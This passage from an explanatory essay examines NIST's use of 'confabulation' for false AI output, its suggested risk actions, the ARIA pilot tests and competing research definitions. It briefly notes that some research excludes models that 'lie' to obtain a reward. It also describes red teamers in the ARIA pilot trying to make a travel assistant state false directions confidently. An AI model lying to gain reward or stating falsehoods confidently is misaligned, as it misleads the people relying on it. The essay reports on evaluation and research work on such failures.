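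AI could do some of this checking, but a test by Liu and colleagues suggests it is not yet reliable. They inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and added false case summaries written by LLMs. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84.4 percent of the errors overall but only 52.8 percent of wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55 percent. Combined with the overall catch rate, that score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

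Two other actions concern the quality of the evidence. MS-2.5-001 advises against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. NIST notes in an appendix that a good result on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. MS-4.2-002 suggests evaluating the system in real-world conditions. For a scribe, that would mean testing it in noisy consultations with actual patients as well as on scripted recordings.

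Suggested action MG-4.3-002 is to record errors, near-misses and negative impacts after deployment. A false sentence that a physician deletes before signing a note is a near-miss, so these records would show how many errors physicians catch. To estimate the share of errors they catch, a hospital would also need a second person to look for errors in signed notes. None of the eighteen actions is specifically about measuring how often reviewers catch false output, even though NIST recognizes that automation bias makes confabulation worse.

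The tags are also an incomplete guide. MP-2.3-003 suggests fact-checking what a system generates, and MP-2.3-001 suggests comparing output with data known to be correct. Both are obvious defences against confabulation, but NIST tags them only "Information Integrity". An organisation that looked up only the actions tagged "Confabulation" would miss them.

These actions are voluntary, and NIST notes that not all of them apply to every organisation. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two hospitals could follow GV-1.3-002 and set very different limits. Some legal bodies are considering firmer rules. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a court filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not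 fabricated.

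## Has anyone else adopted the term?

Some organisations have adopted "confabulation", but mostly alongside "hallucination". The clearest case is HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security and uses a definition almost identical to NIST's. Some researchers also use the word, but in a narrower sense than NIST does.

Only documents written after July 2024 can show whether people followed the final Profile. Using the word "confabulation" is weak evidence by itself, because people already used it before the Profile came out. Citing the Profile or repeating NIST's definition is stronger evidence.

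### Before the Profile

In June 2024, Sui and colleagues wrote that "confabulation" had become popular in public discussion of AI but was not yet widespread in academic papers. They added that language-processing researchers often treated it as a synonym for "hallucination", as NIST does.

"Hallucination" was more familiar, but researchers did not agree on what it meant. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 papers that defined the term. In translation, it could mean fluent output that had nothing to do with the source text. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for something they wanted software to do, which was to add pixels to sharpen a blurry image.

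Maleki and colleagues also listed alternatives. They cited two papers for "confabulation", only one of which defined it, and noted that the word, like "hallucination", has links to mental illness. They preferred "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns in the training data without understanding them) and "hasty generalization" (drawing a strong conclusion from too little data). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that about 40 percent of the researchers Venkit and colleagues surveyed in 2024 preferred "fabrication". NIST chose "confabulation", which Maleki and colleagues had not preferred, and reported objections to "fabrication".

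None of this shows how common "confabulation" was at the time. Maleki and colleagues searched for papers containing "hallucination", so they would have missed any that used only "confabulation".

The US Defense Department's AI lexicon defines "hallucination" as an incident in which an LLM generates something "inaccurate but plausible-sounding", and has no entry for "confabulation". The department's Chief Digital and AI Office probably compiled it before the Profile came out, so the choice of word shouldn't be read as a rejection of NIST's term. The lexicon is undated, but it describes LLMs "as of December 2023" and cites sources from as late as January 2024. The office was also willing to borrow from NIST, since it took its definition of "language model" from NIST's 2023 glossary.

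### NIST's own usage

In the Profile, NIST promised to write a glossary of terms for managing the risks of generative AI and add it to a larger glossary called *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. NIST's *Glossary* page describes the larger glossary as a beta version in a spreadsheet, with a final release to come "at a later date".

NIST has also used the word in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that tests how AI applications behave when people use them. NIST told AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, that the scenarios in ARIA's pilot represented risks selected from the Profile. In the Pathfinder scenario, an application helps someone plan a trip.

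*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for the risk in its Pathfinder scenario, with examples including an impossible itinerary and an invented landmark. It notes that people colloquially say "hallucinations" or "fabrications". Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues wanted to find out how confabulations arise and how people perceive them. They first issued the plan in May 2024, two months before the final Profile, so they were presumably following the Profile's April draft.

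Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to NIST. Each application went through three kinds of test. For Pathfinder, the first used scripted questions, such as how to get from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor by public transport. In the second, "red teamers" tried to make the application fail. In the third, people used it to plan their own trips.

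NIST (2025) published the results that November, along with its instructions to testers, which contain neither "confabulation" nor "hallucination". NIST asked red teamers to get the application to "confidently state non-factual travel information", such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. It explained that this task stood in for risks where AI models "confidently state false information". The report's glossary has no entry for either word.

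NIST may have wanted instructions that testers would understand at once. Still, the instructions show that NIST could describe the risk to ordinary people without a special term. The description includes the word "confidently", but NIST handled confidence more carefully when it assessed the conversations. Annotators considered whether a user could perceive the output as confident, which treats confidence as an impression the text gives rather than a state of the software.

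The pilot also provides limited evidence of how people perceive unreliable output. NIST published risk scores out of 10 for one Pathfinder application, with higher scores meaning more risk. When people used it to plan their own trips, their questionnaire answers produced a score of 1.67, while expert annotators' judgements produced 3.06. In the red-team test, the scores were 2.24 and 3.52. These differences are consistent with users overlooking some false statements. But the results cover only one application, the users and annotators answered different questions, and the scores also reflect other factors, such as how helpful the answers were.

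### Organisations that cite the Profile

HITRUST has adopted both the term and, with small changes, NIST's short definition. It lists confabulation among the threats to AI systems that its security programme addresses. Its description differs from NIST's only in saying "incorrect" instead of "erroneous or false" and in adding developers to the people who may be misled. It also gives the same colloquial names and cites Section 2.2 of the Profile.

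HITRUST's reason for choosing the word is different, though. It regards confabulation as almost always unwanted, but hallucination as often a useful feature of systems whose output involves chance. On this view, an invented plot for a novel would be a hallucination but not a confabulation. HITRUST says that NIST addresses the same distinction, and quotes footnote 6 as evidence.

That misreads footnote 6, which concerns anthropomorphism. NIST treats the two words as names for the same thing. NIST's footnote about creative images, audio and video would have been a better citation because it separates wanted from unwanted invention, though it doesn't use a different word for each either.

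HITRUST says it took many of the AI definitions in its glossary from NIST's glossary. HITRUST's entry for "confabulation" begins with a stable pattern of activation in an artificial neural network that does not match anything the network learned before. That is a false memory inside the network, while the Profile and HITRUST's own threat description both concern the network's output. A company preparing for certification could therefore find two quite different meanings in HITRUST's material.

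Lawyers who advise companies on the Profile have also repeated the word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary from that August, lists confabulation among the most significant risks and explains that people commonly call it "hallucinations". This is weaker evidence of adoption than HITRUST's entry, because anyone summarizing the Profile has to mention its terms. Companies that use the Profile also have a reason to learn the word, since NIST uses it as one of the tags on its suggested actions.

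### A narrower meaning in research

In June 2024, a month before the Profile came out, Farquhar and colleagues published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in Nature. The paper uses "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that controls the software's random choices.

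They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and cases in which a model "lies" to obtain a reward. In their view, these errors have different causes, so putting them all in one category is unhelpful.

Suppose a town's library opened in 1926, but a popular website gives the year as 1911 and many other sites have copied it. A chatbot trained on those pages answers 1911 every time. NIST would call this a confabulation because the answer is false and the chatbot presents it confidently, but Farquhar and colleagues would not, because the answer is consistent and the error comes from the training data. If the chatbot instead answered 1911, 1926 and 1931 on different tries, its wrong answers would count as confabulations under both definitions.

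The difference has practical consequences because Farquhar and colleagues built a detector for confabulations in their sense. As their plain-language account of *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* explains, the software asks the model the same question about five times. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "1911" and "It opened in 1911" count as one answer. Finally, it measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

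semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. If three of five answers give 1911, one gives 1926 and one gives 1931, the semantic entropy is about 0.95, which suggests that the model is unreliable on this question. The entropy is zero if all five answers give 1911, but also if all five give the correct year, so the detector cannot distinguish consistent errors from consistently correct answers.

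The software can also group the answers wrongly. In one of the researchers' examples, it put answers with a full date in a different group from those with only the year, so it treated the model as uncertain even though the answers did not conflict.

Farquhar acknowledged the method's main limitation in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024). He said that it would not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". A hospital that relied on this detector to enforce a limit on confabulations in NIST's sense could miss the errors that a model repeats most reliably, so it would still have to check answers against the facts.

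Other researchers have since used the narrower meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "confabulation" for answers that a model generates without enough knowledge and that are therefore arbitrary or inconsistent when someone repeats the question.

Even this narrower meaning is not settled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also from 2026, Kim and colleagues look for the opposite pattern. They rephrase a question without adding hints, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how the software picks each token. If the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If it gives the right answer even once, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people answer "two" when asked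 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah's ark.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only when the model seems to lack the information or cannot retrieve it, because the clinical term is linked to missing memories. Farquhar and colleagues use a model's answers about the drug sotorasib as their example of confabulation, but under Kim and colleagues' definition these would count as a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gets them right. Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, co-wrote both papers.

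The table shows how the three definitions classify a chatbot's wrong answers about the library.

| Answers when the correct year is 1926 | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 every time, however the user phrases the question | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1911 at first, but sometimes 1926 on later tries | Confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
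| 1911, 1931 or 1940 on different tries, but never 1926 | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues' definition also has a limitation. A model that fails on ten versions of a question might succeed on the eleventh, so their count of confabulations is an upper bound on the number of facts the model cannot produce. In their tests, the classification became fairly stable after about ten rephrasings.

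Their distinction helps predict which errors developers can fix. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions. Confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, even when the model received outside information. NIST's definition covers both types, so counting errors by that definition would hide this difference.

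### Later documents that keep "hallucination"

Kim and colleagues considered "confabulation" as a general term but kept "hallucination" because, in their view, "confabulation" describes only one type of error. They based this choice on the clinical meaning of "confabulation" and were not responding to NIST's argument about anthropomorphism.

Other authors have kept "hallucination" without explaining why. OpenAI's researchers used "hallucinate" in the title of their 2025 paper on the causes of false output. The software company Databricks listed "LLM hallucinations" as a risk in its AI security framework of September 2024. One 2025 paper uses both words in its title, *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP): A Dataset for Scientific Hallucination Detection*.

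Familiarity is enough to explain these choices, and none of them shows that anyone considered NIST's word and rejected it. Maleki and colleagues note that "hallucinate" was a word of the year for 2023 and that Dictionary.com reported a 46 percent rise in searches for it. An author who wants people to find a paper has good reason to put the familiar word in the title.

Readers also cannot assume that "hallucination" in a research paper means what NIST means by "confabulation". Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error, which is the core of NIST's short definition. In a survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1911". Only four said they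 had done so in their own work.
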